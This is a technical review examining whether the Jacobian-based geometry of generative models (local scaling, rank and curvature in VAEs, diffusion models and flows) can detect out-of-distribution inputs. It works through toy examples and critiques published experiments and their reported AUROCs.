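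Local scaling is now higher in the clusters than in the gap, the reverse of before. The sample density is unchanged because the change in latent density exactly offsets the change in local scaling.

This reversal required a new latent distribution. If the latents must be uniform both before and after applying h, then h must preserve volume, and each sample's local scaling stays the same. Gaussian latents, however, can keep their distribution while local scaling changes. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves that in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can exchange the densities of any two points without changing the overall distribution. The map converts the distribution to a uniform one, rotates a small region so that the two points change places, and then undoes the conversion.

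Applying such a map to the latents at the origin and at distance 4 raises the local scaling of the outer sample by 8 and lowers that of the inner sample by 8. If the inner sample's local scaling was higher by less than 16, the order reverses. The latents still follow a standard Gaussian, and the samples have not changed.

Local rank can change even when local scaling does not. Hauberg describes a "swirl" that rotates each latent around the origin by an angle of sin(πr), where r is its distance from the origin. The swirl preserves both volume and the Gaussian distribution. Suppose G copies two latent coordinates to the output, so that both singular values are 1 and the local rank is 2. After the swirl, the singular values at r = 2 are 6.44 and 0.16. Their product is still 1, so local scaling remains 0, but the local rank drops to 1.12. Exact rank, however, does not change under any smooth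 relabelling with a smooth inverse, because multiplying a matrix by an invertible one does not alter its rank.

Hauberg concludes that an analysis based on ordinary latent coordinates can succeed only by luck or through unspecified aspects of the model. Those aspects may matter a great deal in practice. Training is biased towards smooth functions, so it does not select at random from all possible labellings, and it might produce a similar order of local scaling every time. The mathematics allows this but does not guarantee it.

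### Even a perfect density is not enough

Computing ln p_Z(z) − ψ(z), the log density of the sample, removes local scaling's dependence on how we label the latents. However, Le Lan and Dinh show that the log density depends on how we encode the samples.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that an invertible re-encoding of the data should not affect whether something is an anomaly. A photograph of a dog does not become unusual when someone saves it in another lossless format. Densities violate this principle because re-encoding stretches the space of samples and changes the density at each point by a different factor. They prove that, for almost any ranking of the samples, there is an invertible re-encoding that alters only one coordinate and makes the true density produce that ranking.

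They also give an example with coloured pixels. Almost all the pixels are dark, with colours spread evenly over a cube of 10 by 10 by 10 units. About one in a thousand is white, with colours confined to a cube of 1 by 1 by 1. (The paper prints a much smaller share of white pixels, but its conclusion holds only with this one.) White is a thousand times rarer than dark but also a thousand times more concentrated, so the two have the same density. A density threshold flags a few pixels of one particular dark grey, but not the white pixels, which most people would call the anomalies.

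One reply to this argument is that practitioners do not choose encodings to mislead a detector. Le Lan and Dinh grant this but point out that image formats still reflect choices unrelated to anomalies, such as how a camera responds to colour or how someone shrank the images.

Another reply, made in a concurrent paper, is that anomalies have zero density under the true distribution. If photographs of house numbers can never occur in a distribution of animals and vehicles, a perfect model gives them zero density in every encoding, and real detectors fail because their models are imperfect. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes every image possible, and that nobody knows in general whether anomalies lie outside the distribution. The disagreement is about an assumption that one cannot check from the training data alone.

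A third option is to accept the argument and change the score. The new score can be the density of the data divided by the density of a chosen background distribution. Re-encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Choosing the background requires the user to say what anomalies might look like. Comparing the probabilities of regions instead of the densities at points also avoids the problem, but it requires choosing the regions.

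The argument applies more strongly to local scaling than to density. Everyone who uses an image collection can agree on a pixel format, but each training run produces its own labelling of the latents.

### Quantities that do not depend on the labelling

A quantity is identifiable if it takes the same value in every model that produces the same distribution of samples. Ordinary latent distances are not identifiable. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of model repeatedly on gene-activity data from cells, and the distances between cell types differed considerably from run to run.

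Syrota and colleagues then prove that several geometric quantities are identifiable when measured through the decoder, including the lengths of curves, angles, curvature, the volumes of regions and the length of the shortest path along the manifold between two samples. Two models that learn the same manifold can label its points differently, but relabelling does not change its shape. The proof assumes that every model learns the same manifold, that the latent space is bounded, and that the decoders are smooth and injective with full column rank. They acknowledge that VAEs need not be injective, though their method also gave more stable distances in experiments on two VAEs.

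The theorem makes the volume of a region of the manifold identifiable, but not local scaling. In the table above, the gap between the clusters has length 8 under both labellings, while its local scaling is 5.99 under one and 0 under the other. Exact rank is identifiable, but the theorem assumes full column rank, so exact rank is the same at every latent and cannot distinguish one sample from another.

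## Controlled experiments where the true manifold is known

Mathematically, local scaling can rise, fall or stay constant as a latent moves away from the data, so only experiments can show what trained networks do. Small artificial datasets and robot arms are good first tests because their true manifolds are known.

### A surface with five bumps

In *Understanding the Local Geometry of Generative Model Manifolds*, Humayun and colleagues trained a three-layer generator of width 20 to map two latent coordinates to a surface in three-dimensional space. They defined the true surface as a mixture of five Gaussian bumps. They drew latents uniformly, and the slope matrices had full rank, so the change-of-variables formula should hold as long as the surface does not intersect itself.

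To check this without using the Jacobian, they estimated the density of the generated samples with a kernel density estimator, which places a small smooth bump on every sample and adds up the bumps. In the resulting plots, the estimated density is low where local scaling is high, and vice versa.

Suppose, as a simplified case, that the generator copies both latent coordinates and adds a height. On flat ground it leaves areas unchanged, so local scaling is 0. On a hillside with a slope of 2, it stretches areas by √(1 + 2²) = 2.24, so local scaling is 0.80. Samples are therefore sparser on the hillside, but the hillside is still part of the true surface. The experiment supports the link between scaling and density but does not test whether scaling reveals points off the surface.

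### A diffusion model trained on a dinosaur

Humayun and colleagues tested points off the manifold with a diffusion model trained on a toy dataset of points in the plane that form a drawing of a dinosaur. This experiment has no separate latent space. They laid a grid over the square from −6 to 6 in both coordinates, fed each grid point to the network as if it were a noisy sample, and computed the Jacobian of the output with respect to that input. They repeated this for noise levels from zero to 66% of the maximum, T.

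After 125,000 training iterations, average local scaling and local rank were lower on the manifold (within 0.05 units of the training data) than off it at the lower noise levels, and local complexity was higher. This pattern was visible after 11,395 iterations and became clearer with further training. In the last few denoising steps, where little noise remains, scaling and rank hardly varied across the grid.

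This experiment is the most direct evidence that the geometry differs on and off the manifold, but it is weaker evidence that this difference can be used to detect OOD inputs. Humayun and colleagues report differences between averages, not how often a threshold would classify a point correctly. The difference also depends on the noise level, which a user would have to choose before seeing any OOD data. In two dimensions, local rank can only vary between 1 and 2, so the experiment provides little evidence about a decoder with thousands of directions.

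The 0.05-unit rule is also a problem because a diffusion model trains on noisy inputs. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, only about 13% of the noisy versions of points on a straight stretch of the outline land within 0.05 units of it. Many grid points that count as off the manifold are therefore ordinary inputs for the network at that noise level.

### Why a denoiser's Jacobian depends on the data

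For an ideal denoiser, the Jacobian has a statistical meaning. Let x be a clean sample and y a noisy version of it, with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to every coordinate. The ideal denoiser D outputs the average of all clean samples that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. Its Jacobian is

J(y) = Cov(x | y) / σ²

where Cov(x | y) is the covariance matrix of the clean sample given the noisy one. It describes how uncertain the clean sample still is, and in which directions. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, derive this identity and trace the underlying relationship to a 1961 paper by Miyasawa. The argument has three steps:

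1. Given y, a candidate x has a weight proportional to p(x) exp(−|y − x|² / 2σ²), where p(x) is its probability density in the data.
2. Moving y by a small step h multiplies this weight by exp(x·h / σ²), apart from a factor that is the same for every candidate. Candidates that lie further in the direction of h gain weight.
3. The weighted average therefore moves by Cov(x | y) h / σ². If the candidates are all close together, reweighting them hardly moves the average. If they are far apart, it moves a lot.

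Many diffusion models also shrink the clean sample before adding noise. This multiplies the Jacobian by a further factor that depends on the noise level but not on the sample. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (Graikos, Jojic and Samaras, 2026) gives the full derivation for one such model.

### Two data points

The smallest useful example has two data points, at −1 and +1, each with probability one half. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the ideal denoiser is D(x) = tanh(4x), where x is now the noisy input. Its slope is 4/cosh²(4x), and local scaling is the logarithm of this slope.

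At x = 0, midway between the data points, the input is equally likely to have come from either one. A small step to either side changes the denoiser's estimate sharply, so the slope is 4 and local scaling is 1.39. At a data point, the input almost certainly came from that point, so the slope is only 0.005 and local scaling is −5.2. At x = 3, the input is even less likely to have come from −1 than it was at x = 1, and local scaling falls to −21.

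A threshold that flags high scaling would correctly flag the gap between the data points. It would also make x = 3 look far more typical than the data, even though 3 is four noise standard deviations from the nearest data point. The covariance measures uncertainty about which clean sample produced the input, and that uncertainty can be very small even when the input is far from the data.

Malformed images may be a real-world counterpart of the gap. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the starting noise tended to alter generated hands more if human labellers had judged them malformed.

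The contrast also depends on the noise level. With a standard deviation of 2, local scaling is −1.39 midway, −1.45 at a data point and −1.90 at x = 3, so the three inputs are hard to tell apart. For the ideal denoiser, the contrast keeps growing as the noise shrinks. A trained network may behave differently at very low noise, where it can do well by copying its input. Copying has the same Jacobian everywhere, which might explain why the dinosaur model showed so little variation in its last steps.

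For Gaussian data in any number of dimensions, the ideal denoiser is an affine function, so its local scaling and local rank are the same everywhere and cannot distinguish out-of-distribution inputs at any noise level. For example, if one-dimensional data have mean 0 and variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, the ideal denoiser multiplies its input by 0.8, so its slope is 0.8 at x = 0, x = 3 and x = 300. Local scaling and local rank vary only if the data have features that a Gaussian lacks, such as separate clusters or a curved manifold.

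### Averages over a grid

In the two-point example, whether average local scaling is higher on or off the manifold depends on how much of the grid lies between the data points and how much lies beyond them. The ideal denoiser's local scaling is −5.2 at the data points. Its average from −6 to 6 is about −21, so scaling is higher on the manifold than off it, the opposite of Humayun and colleagues' dinosaur result. Its average from −1 to 1 is −1.4, so the order agrees with theirs.

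Another possible explanation is that the network estimates the noise, (y − D(y)) / σ, instead of a clean sample, as diffusion models of the type Humayun and colleagues trained usually do. The Jacobian of this estimate is (I − J) / σ, where I is the identity matrix, and it can behave very differently from J.

Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. For ideal networks, the values are as follows.

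| Input | Scaling, clean-sample output | Rank, clean-sample output | Scaling, noise output | Rank, noise output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the circle | 5.1 | 2.00 | 8.1 | 2.00 |
| On the circle | −3.9 | 1.10 | −0.7 | 1.10 |
| At distance 3 from the centre | −7.2 | 1.04 | 2.8 | 1.96 |

If the network outputs a clean sample, the remote input again has the lowest scaling. If it outputs the noise, both scaling and rank are lowest on the circle, as in the dinosaur experiment. Moving an input along the circle moves the clean estimate by almost the same amount, so the noise estimate barely changes and one singular value is close to zero. This happens only near the circle. At distance 3, a sideways step moves the clean estimate by only a third as much as the input, so the noise estimate changes more.

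Using a noise output does not solve the problem for every dataset. In the two-point example, the noise output's local scaling is 0.69 both at a data point and at x = 3, because the data do not continue in any direction from an isolated point. A detector's behaviour therefore depends on both the data and the output it differentiates.

### Trained networks depart from the ideal

The identity holds for an ideal denoiser, but a network is trained to produce accurate outputs, not accurate slopes. *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems Using Optimal Posterior Covariance* (2024) notes that a small denoising error does not guarantee a small error in higher-order quantities like these slopes.

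Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, measured the discrepancy between the learned and ideal Jacobians on a mixture of Gaussians, for which they could calculate the ideal exactly. The ideal Jacobian is a scaled covariance matrix, so it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions). The Jacobians of their trained toy model and of a denoiser trained on ImageNet violated both conditions. Local scaling can hide such violations because it uses singular values, which are never negative.

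Small errors in the slope matter most where the ideal slope is close to zero, because local scaling is the logarithm of the slope. In the two-point example, the ideal slopes at x = 1 and x = 3 are 0.005 and 0.0000000006. If a trained network's slope is too high by 0.02 at both inputs, local scaling becomes −3.7 and −3.9, and the difference between them shrinks from 16 to about 0.2. Errors are also likely to be largest at remote inputs. At this noise level, a training input lands at 3 or beyond only about once in 63,000 draws, so training does little to correct errors there.

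### Robot arms with a known number of free directions

Robotics provides a more demanding test than a drawing in the plane. In *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026) trained diffusion models to produce joint angles that satisfy a constraint on a robot arm. For example, if an arm has six joints and the task fixes the three coordinates of its hand, the valid joint angles form a manifold with 6 − 3 = 3 dimensions. They applied seven constraints to each of two arms, one with six joints and one with seven, which gave 14 manifolds with zero to six dimensions.

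To estimate the manifold's dimension at a valid configuration, they added noise to the configuration many times and collected the network's scores, which are rescaled noise estimates. Near the manifold, the scores point back towards it, so they vary mainly in directions perpendicular to it. The number of large singular values in the matrix of scores gives the number of perpendicular directions, and subtracting this from the total number of coordinates gives the dimension.

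The median estimate matched the true dimension for all 13 manifolds with at least one dimension. For the remaining manifold, a finite set of isolated configurations, the method worked only after a modification. The noise also had to be in an intermediate range. These results show that a trained diffusion model can learn the correct local dimension at points on the manifold, but not how well the estimate separates valid configurations from invalid ones.

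In a second experiment, Rogel Garcia and colleagues compared training configurations with valid configurations that the model had never seen. They trained models of the six-joint arm on between 500 and 50,000 configurations. They computed an effective rank from the squared singular values, instead of counting the strong singular values, and subtracted this rank from 12, the number of coordinates that encode the six angles.

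With 500 training configurations, the estimated dimension was 1.4 at training points and 10.8 to 10.9 at unseen valid points for every constraint. With 50,000 configurations, the two estimates differed by less than 0.3 for all seven constraints. On the seven-joint arm, the gap closed for four constraints and was still shrinking for the other three.

One would expect this large gap from a model that has memorised its training data. Around a memorised point, the scores point back to it from every side, so they span almost all 12 directions and the estimated dimension is low. Around an unseen point, the scores probably all point towards the nearest memorised configuration, so they span little more than one direction and the estimated dimension is close to 12. A detector based on this estimate would flag valid new configurations as OOD, because it would measure whether the model had memorised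 a point, not whether the point satisfied the constraint.

Rogel Garcia and colleagues also examined the Jacobian of the whole chain from a partly noised latent to a configuration. They moved along a straight line between two latents and measured what share of the resulting motion was parallel to the constraint manifold. The median share was about 1.00 for all 13 manifolds with at least one dimension, even where the generated configurations did not satisfy the constraint exactly. In those cases the output moved parallel to the manifold at a fixed distance from it. This agrees with the theoretical point that a Jacobian contains no information about how far a sample is from the manifold.

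### Thresholds do not carry over between models

A user might want to apply a threshold chosen on one model to another. Humayun and colleagues trained VAEs on MNIST handwritten digits and tracked average local scaling and local complexity over the test images. The encoder and decoder each had five layers of width 128. In separate runs, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 to the training images.

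As training progressed, local complexity rose and local scaling fell overall, though not steadily. Late in training, runs with more noise had lower scaling and higher complexity. The starting weights also differed between runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A fixed threshold on local scaling would flag different numbers of the same test images depending on when training stopped.

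The effect of noise is also hard to reconcile with their reading of local scaling as uncertainty. Noise spreads images over a larger volume, which should lower their density, but local scaling fell. One possible explanation is Hauberg's argument about smoothness. Training with noise tends to penalise steep slopes, so the lower scaling could reflect a smoother decoder rather than more typical images.

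Based on the dinosaur experiment, Humayun and colleagues suggested that the better trained of two diffusion models should have lower scaling and rank around the training data. Graikos and colleagues found a different pattern in three image models trained on ImageNet. At each of several noise levels, they added noise to 100 validation images and computed the ten largest eigenvalues of each denoiser's Jacobian. The models that generated better images had larger eigenvalues, although all three removed noise about equally well.

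Graikos and colleagues also used a training penalty to increase the largest eigenvalue on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, which left fewer samples between the clusters. This fits the two-point example, where a steep slope midway between the points means the denoiser switches quickly from one to the other. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because local scaling depends on all the singular values, not just the largest ten. But they do not establish a general rule for how scaling should change as a model improves.

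Recomputing reference values for every model would correct for shifts in the average, but it would not help if a high value also indicated different things in different models. In the dinosaur experiment, high local complexity indicated that a point lay on the manifold. In another VAE, which Humayun and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, images with higher local complexity had larger reconstruction errors, and the generated digits with the highest local complexity had lower quality.

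## Tests on large image generators

Nobody knows the true manifold of a large image generator, so in these experiments "out-of-distribution" means an image from a different dataset, a latent that decodes to a broken image, or a prompt for an impossible object. In Stable Diffusion's decoder, local scaling is higher than usual for photographs with added noise and lower than usual for latents that decode to broken images. Local rank is higher for the broken images, but Humayun and colleagues do not report how accurately it would classify individual images.

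### Chest X-rays

In an appendix plot in the ICLR 2025 version, Humayun and colleagues compare ImageNet photographs, ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, and chest X-rays. The plot uses UMAP, which arranges data points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. The three datasets form separate clusters, but UMAP does not preserve distances between clusters, so a wide gap need not mean a large difference. The caption lists the inputs as local smoothness, local rank and local complexity, so it is unclear whether local scaling was used. Humayun and colleagues give no AUROC and do not state whether scaling or rank was higher for the X-rays.

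Even perfect separation would be hard to interpret here. An X-ray is greyscale, so its red, green and blue values are equal at every pixel. A short script that compares the three channels would separate X-rays from almost all ImageNet photographs without a generative model. X-rays also differ from photographs in contrast, texture and framing, and any of these differences could affect the decoder's Jacobian. Measuring greyscale copies of the ImageNet photographs would show how much the lack of colour matters.

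Treating ImageNet as in-distribution is also an assumption. The caption does not name the model, but the paper's other measurements of ImageNet photographs used Stable Diffusion. That model was trained on LAION, a vast collection of web images that probably includes some X-rays. If so, the experiment compares common images with rare ones, rather than with a kind of image absent from the training data.

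Testing on one out-of-distribution dataset would also not be enough to establish what to expect on others. Results on chest X-rays, for example, provide little evidence of how well local scaling and local rank would detect satellite images or technical drawings.

### A plane through a cat, a dog and a fox

Humayun and colleagues report directions for the plane through the latents of "a cat", "a dog" and "a fox". They measured the decoder across this plane and decoded points on it to see the resulting images.

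Images from inside the triangle between the three latents sometimes had artifacts but remained legible. Outside it, they became increasingly broken, and Humayun and colleagues concluded that these regions lie outside the decoder's domain. Local rank was higher outside the triangle than inside, and local scaling was lower. The 20 latents with the lowest scaling on the plane and the 20 with the highest rank all lay outside the decoder's domain.

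Photographs with added noise, which Humayun and colleagues also count as OOD, have higher scaling than clean ones. A detector that flags high scaling would therefore tend to catch the noisy photographs and miss the broken images, while one that flags low scaling would do the reverse.

The result on the plane fits Hauberg's argument that smooth decoders tend to be flat where they have no training data. High scaling inside the triangle fits the two-cluster example, where the generator has to stretch a narrow gap to get from one cluster to the other. Moving from a cat to a dog may likewise require the image to change quickly.

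However, the inside of the triangle is a questionable reference for normal behaviour, because the diffusion model produced only the three corners. Every other point is a mixture of them. Independent random vectors are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions, so if the three latents are roughly independent and equally long, the centre of the triangle is only 0.58 times as far from the origin as the corners. Points far outside the triangle are much further away. Latents near the centre are therefore too short and those far outside are too long, and length alone might account for much of the pattern.

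Local rank also changed sharply inside the triangle, though it varied more smoothly towards the edges of the plane. A threshold on rank might therefore classify two neighbouring latents differently. Humayun and colleagues examined only one plane and judged the images by eye. Their experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that local scaling always shifts in the same direction for out-of-distribution inputs, but it can't be used to estimate how often rank would detect them.

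### A denoiser trained on faces

Humayun and colleagues tested a denoiser with Stable Diffusion's architecture, trained on the celebrity faces of CelebA-HQ. Because the training data are known, this test defines in-distribution more clearly than the paper's other tests on large models. They measured the denoiser's local scaling on datasets from inside and outside its domain, and compared the distributions with t-tests at noise levels of at least half the maximum.

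They report statistically significant differences at the lower noise levels, which is plausible because heavy noise hides the differences between images. Their dinosaur model best distinguished points on the manifold from points off it at about 17% of the maximum noise level, which is outside the range they tested here. A test at lower noise might have found larger differences.

The text does not identify which datasets had higher scaling. Significance depends on both the number of images and how far apart the groups are. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a t-value of 5 implies an AUROC of about 0.69 with 100 images in each group, but only 0.52 with 10,000. The tests therefore support the claim that a denoiser's geometry differs between datasets, but provide little information about individual images.

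### Memorised prompts

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training image almost exactly. If local scaling measures how atypical an image is, it should be low for these images, because a near-copy of a training image is very typical of the training data.

Humayun and colleagues compared 100 memorised prompts with 100 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They ran 50 denoising steps for each prompt and measured the decoder's local scaling and local rank at the latent after every step. The memorised prompts had lower local scaling on average. Average local rank also differed, but they do not state in the text which group's was higher.

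On the plane, scaling was also lower for latents that decoded to broken images. The two experiments use different reference groups, so their values are not directly comparable, but the direction of each difference suggests that scaling can be low both for near-perfect copies of training images and for broken images.

Part of the difference in scaling may come from timing. Humayun and colleagues observed that memorised images take shape earlier in denoising. Their latents may contain less noise at a given step, and less noise tends to raise scaling. Timing would explain less of the difference at the last steps, when little noise remains in either group.

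The plots show 95% confidence bands for the averages, not the spread of individual prompts. If each group has 100 prompts and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of only 0.61 is enough for the bands to stop overlapping.

The rank values also need care. The plotted averages lie between about 118.8 and 119.8, just below the ceiling of 120 set by the random projection. This looks like a negligible difference, but it may not be. Suppose the decoder stretches equally along m directions, where m is much larger than 120. Random matrix theory then predicts a measured local rank of about

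120 − 1,800/m

A value of 118.8 corresponds to about 1,500 directions, and 119.8 to about 9,000. Uneven stretching would also lower the measured rank, so these figures do not estimate the decoder's true rank. They show that the projection compresses large differences in the number of directions into the last unit below 120, where small measurement errors matter most.

### Prompts for impossible objects

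Liang and colleagues compared images that the model had generated from text, so they used no encoder or outside dataset. They paired prompts, such as one for an ordinary chair and one for a melting chair, and used the same random seeds for both. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they claim to provide "a robust intrinsic metric for diagnosing generative reliability".

Three scores were tested as detectors on 500 normal and 500 OOD images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The right-hand column below shows the AUROC each score would have if its sign were reversed.

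| Score | Reported AUROC | AUROC with reversed sign |
|---|---|---|
| Local scaling | 0.199 | 0.801 |
| Curvature | 0.427 | 0.573 |
| Curvature divided by projected high-frequency energy | 0.816 | 0.184 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that neither scaling nor curvature works alone and that the ratio does. But a score with an AUROC of 0.199 separates the groups almost as well as one with 0.816, because reversing it gives an AUROC of 0.801. If the 1,000 images are independent, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.014, so the gap between 0.801 and 0.816 is too small to establish that the ratio is better.

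0.816 is also not very high for a practical detector. If the scores of normal and anomalous images follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the normal images would catch only about 35% of the anomalous ones.

### Curvature divided by high-frequency energy

To compute the ratio for an image, Liang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They find the direction v in a random subspace of the latent space along which the image changes fastest.
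2. They repeat this at nearby latents. The average change in v, divided by the distance moved, is the curvature measure, which they call local complexity.
3. Back at the original latent, they compute J v, where J is the Jacobian. This is itself an image, and it shows how fast each pixel changes as the latent moves along v.
4. They apply a Laplacian filter to this image. The filter responds to edges and fine texture and ignores even changes in brightness. The variance of the result is the projected high-frequency energy (PHFE).
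5. They divide the curvature by the PHFE.

If moving along v brightens the whole picture evenly, PHFE is zero. If it sharpens the texture of an animal's fur, PHFE is high. (Step 2 needs some care, because −v is as valid an answer as v. The printed formula would count a change of sign as a large turn, so an implementation has to align the signs first.)

The ratio relies on curvature and PHFE being less correlated under OOD prompts than under normal ones. Under normal prompts, images with higher curvature tended to have higher PHFE, with a rank correlation of 0.41. Under OOD prompts, the correlation fell to 0.08, a drop of about 80%. Liang and colleagues call this "geometric decoupling" and interpret it as curvature no longer encoding detail. On FLUX.1, another large image generator, the correlation fell by 40%, but they report no AUROC for that model.

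A weaker correlation between curvature and PHFE within a group does not imply a higher ratio for each of its members. If the two vary independently in the OOD group, their ratio could be higher than normal, lower or the same, depending on their averages. The weaker correlation therefore does not fully explain the ratio's success, and local scaling may explain much of it.

PHFE depends directly on how strongly the generator stretches. Doubling every singular value of J doubles the pixel changes in J v and quadruples PHFE. Local scaling also rises, but the curvature stays the same because the direction v has not changed, so the ratio of curvature to PHFE falls to a quarter. Dividing by PHFE therefore tends to lower the score where the generator stretches more, which is consistent with the ratio and local scaling having AUROCs on opposite sides of 0.5. Using PHFE alone as a detector would help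 test this explanation, but Liang and colleagues do not report its AUROC.

### Which images had higher scaling

If OOD images were the positive class, as is usual, an AUROC of 0.199 means that an OOD image had lower scaling than a normal image in about 80% of pairs. But Liang and colleagues write that OOD prompts cause an "abnormal surge" in both scaling and curvature. They do not state which class they treated as positive or report the average scaling or curvature for either group.

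The PHFE values reported for both groups suggest that the scoring was reversed. The median was 158.5 for normal images and 252.8 for OOD images, about 59% higher. At equal curvature, these values would make the ratio 37% lower for an OOD image. Curvature differed little between the groups, so the ratio should usually be lower for OOD images, and an AUROC of 0.816 makes sense if normal images were the positive class. If the same holds for local scaling, OOD images had higher scaling in about 80% of pairings, which agrees with the reported surge. This inference assumes that the medians and the AUROCs describe comparable sets of images.

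In a separate experiment with a consistent result, Liang and colleagues took pairs of random noise latents and moved from one to the other in 20 steps. At each point they ran the diffusion model under a normal prompt and an OOD prompt, and recorded the final latent. The average distance between successive final latents was 0.259 under normal prompts and 0.304 under OOD prompts, which is 17% more. This measures stretching along one path through the noise, while local scaling measures the change of volume in all directions. But small differences in stretching add up across directions. If the generator stretched 17% more along each of 100 directions, local scaling would rise by 16.

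The paper also includes heat maps of individual images, with bright spots on the beak of a chicken with teeth, the melting parts of a chair and the wings of a flying penguin. It labels these as maps of local complexity, but its appendix describes them as showing how strongly each pixel responds to changes in the latent, which measures stretching rather than curvature. The maps suggest that the generator stretches most around the impossible feature, though beaks and wings also have sharp edges in ordinary images.

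If scaling was higher for OOD images, the detection result undermines Liang and colleagues' explanation of it. They describe wasted curvature as high curvature with low PHFE, which would produce a high ratio. Judging by the numbers, though, OOD images had a low ratio because their PHFE was high. If OOD images were the positive class after all, the ratio fits the explanation, but the reported surge in scaling and the PHFE medians become hard to understand.

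Liang and colleagues call their method annotation-free because it computes a score without human labels. But to apply either score, a user must first decide whether high or low values indicate an anomaly and where to set the threshold, which requires some examples that someone has already identified as normal or anomalous.

### What the prompt pairs control for

Both images in a pair start from the same noise, which removes some differences between the groups. But the prompts often change more than the impossible feature. The normal fish swims in a river among plants, while the OOD fish walks across desert sand. The normal penguin swims underwater, while the OOD penguin flies above snowy mountains. A score that responds to the difference between water and sand could separate the normal fish from the OOD fish without detecting anything wrong with the OOD fish's anatomy. A better control for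 the walking fish would be an ordinary desert animal on the same sand.

The number of prompts also matters. Liang and colleagues calculated the correlations from 900 images per condition, and they mention generating 100 images per category, which would fit about nine prompt pairs. They argue that the diversity of seeds makes the results statistically sound. Using different seeds shows how much the score varies among images of a melting chair, but the relevant sample size for predicting whether another kind of anomaly will behave the same way is the number of prompt pairs. The standard error of 0.014 does not include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

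Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects an anomaly only if it appears in the image. Prompts for violations of physics, such as water flowing upwards, often produced a realistic scene instead, and the geometry remained normal. This is reasonable for a detector of bad images, but it means the method misses unusual prompts when the resulting images look normal. An appendix also mentions choosing seeds to obtain "Confirmed Hallucinations". If the detection test used seeds chosen this way, the AUROCs measure performance on clear anomalies that somebody had already recognised, and performance on unselected images could be lower.

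They do not compute local rank, so their evidence on it is indirect. Their argument that OOD prompts cause a collapse in dimensionality rests on how much the direction of greatest change at one latent overlaps with the weaker directions at a neighbouring latent. For the melting chair, the overlap with the second direction fell from 0.140 to 0.084. This overlap measures how far the main direction turns between neighbours, not how many directions the generator uses. A smaller overlap means less turning, which is also hard to reconcile with a surge in curvature.

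The eigenvalues provide a more direct comparison. The largest accounted for 59.9% of the total in normal images and 57.8% in OOD images. The stretching was therefore slightly less concentrated in the OOD group, which suggests a higher local rank rather than a collapse. The difference is small compared with the standard deviation across images, which was about 13 percentage points. If both groups followed bell curves with that spread, the AUROC would be about 0.54.

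### Directions across the experiments

The table gives each direction relative to that experiment's reference group. The OOD label does not fit the memorised prompts, because they reproduce training images.

| Study | Meaning of OOD | Local scaling | Local rank | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humayun and colleagues, chest X-rays | Foreign dataset | Not reported | Direction not reported | Weak: one greyscale dataset, shown only in a plot of combined measurements |
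| Humayun and colleagues, latent plane | Latent that decodes to a broken image | Lower | Higher | Weak: one plane, visual judgement only |
| Humayun and colleagues, CelebA-HQ denoiser | Foreign datasets | Different, direction not stated | Not reported | Weak for detection: significance tests only |
| Humayun and colleagues, memorised prompts | Not OOD: copies of training images | Lower | Different, direction not stated | Moderate for averages: 100 prompts per group, no AUROC |
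| Liang and colleagues, impossible objects | Prompt with an incompatible requirement | Probably higher, but scoring direction unclear | Not measured; eigenvalues slightly less concentrated | Moderate for separation on Stable Diffusion 3.5; weak for other anomalies |

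## Benchmark results for densities that include local scaling

Most evidence on local scaling from standard OOD benchmarks is indirect. The log-likelihood of a normalizing flow includes local scaling as one of its two terms, and researchers have tested this log-likelihood as an OOD score since 2018. In the best-known result, the score fails because flows trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers.

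### Two sign conventions for one density

For a flow, the change-of-variables formula is exact. Kamkari and colleagues differentiate the generator, which gives

ln p_X(x) = ln p_Z(z) − ln |det J_G(z)|

The absolute value of the determinant is the product of the singular values, so ln |det J_G(z)| is local scaling. Other papers, such as *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), differentiate the inverse map f, which turns a sample into its latent:

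ln p_X(x) = ln p_Z(z) + ln |det J_f(x)|

The two expressions are equal because J_f is the inverse of J_G. If the generator stretches volume by a factor of 4 near z, f shrinks it by the same factor. Local scaling is then ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and the volume term (the determinant's contribution to the log-likelihood) is −1.39 under both conventions. A high volume term therefore always means low local scaling, but a "high log-determinant" can mean high or low local scaling, depending on the paper's convention.

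Flow benchmarks provide no evidence about local rank, because the likelihood depends only on the product of the singular values.

### House numbers in a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the flow Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of house numbers. They repeated the test with FashionMNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, and the handwritten digits of MNIST. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values, so lower values mean higher likelihood.

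| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

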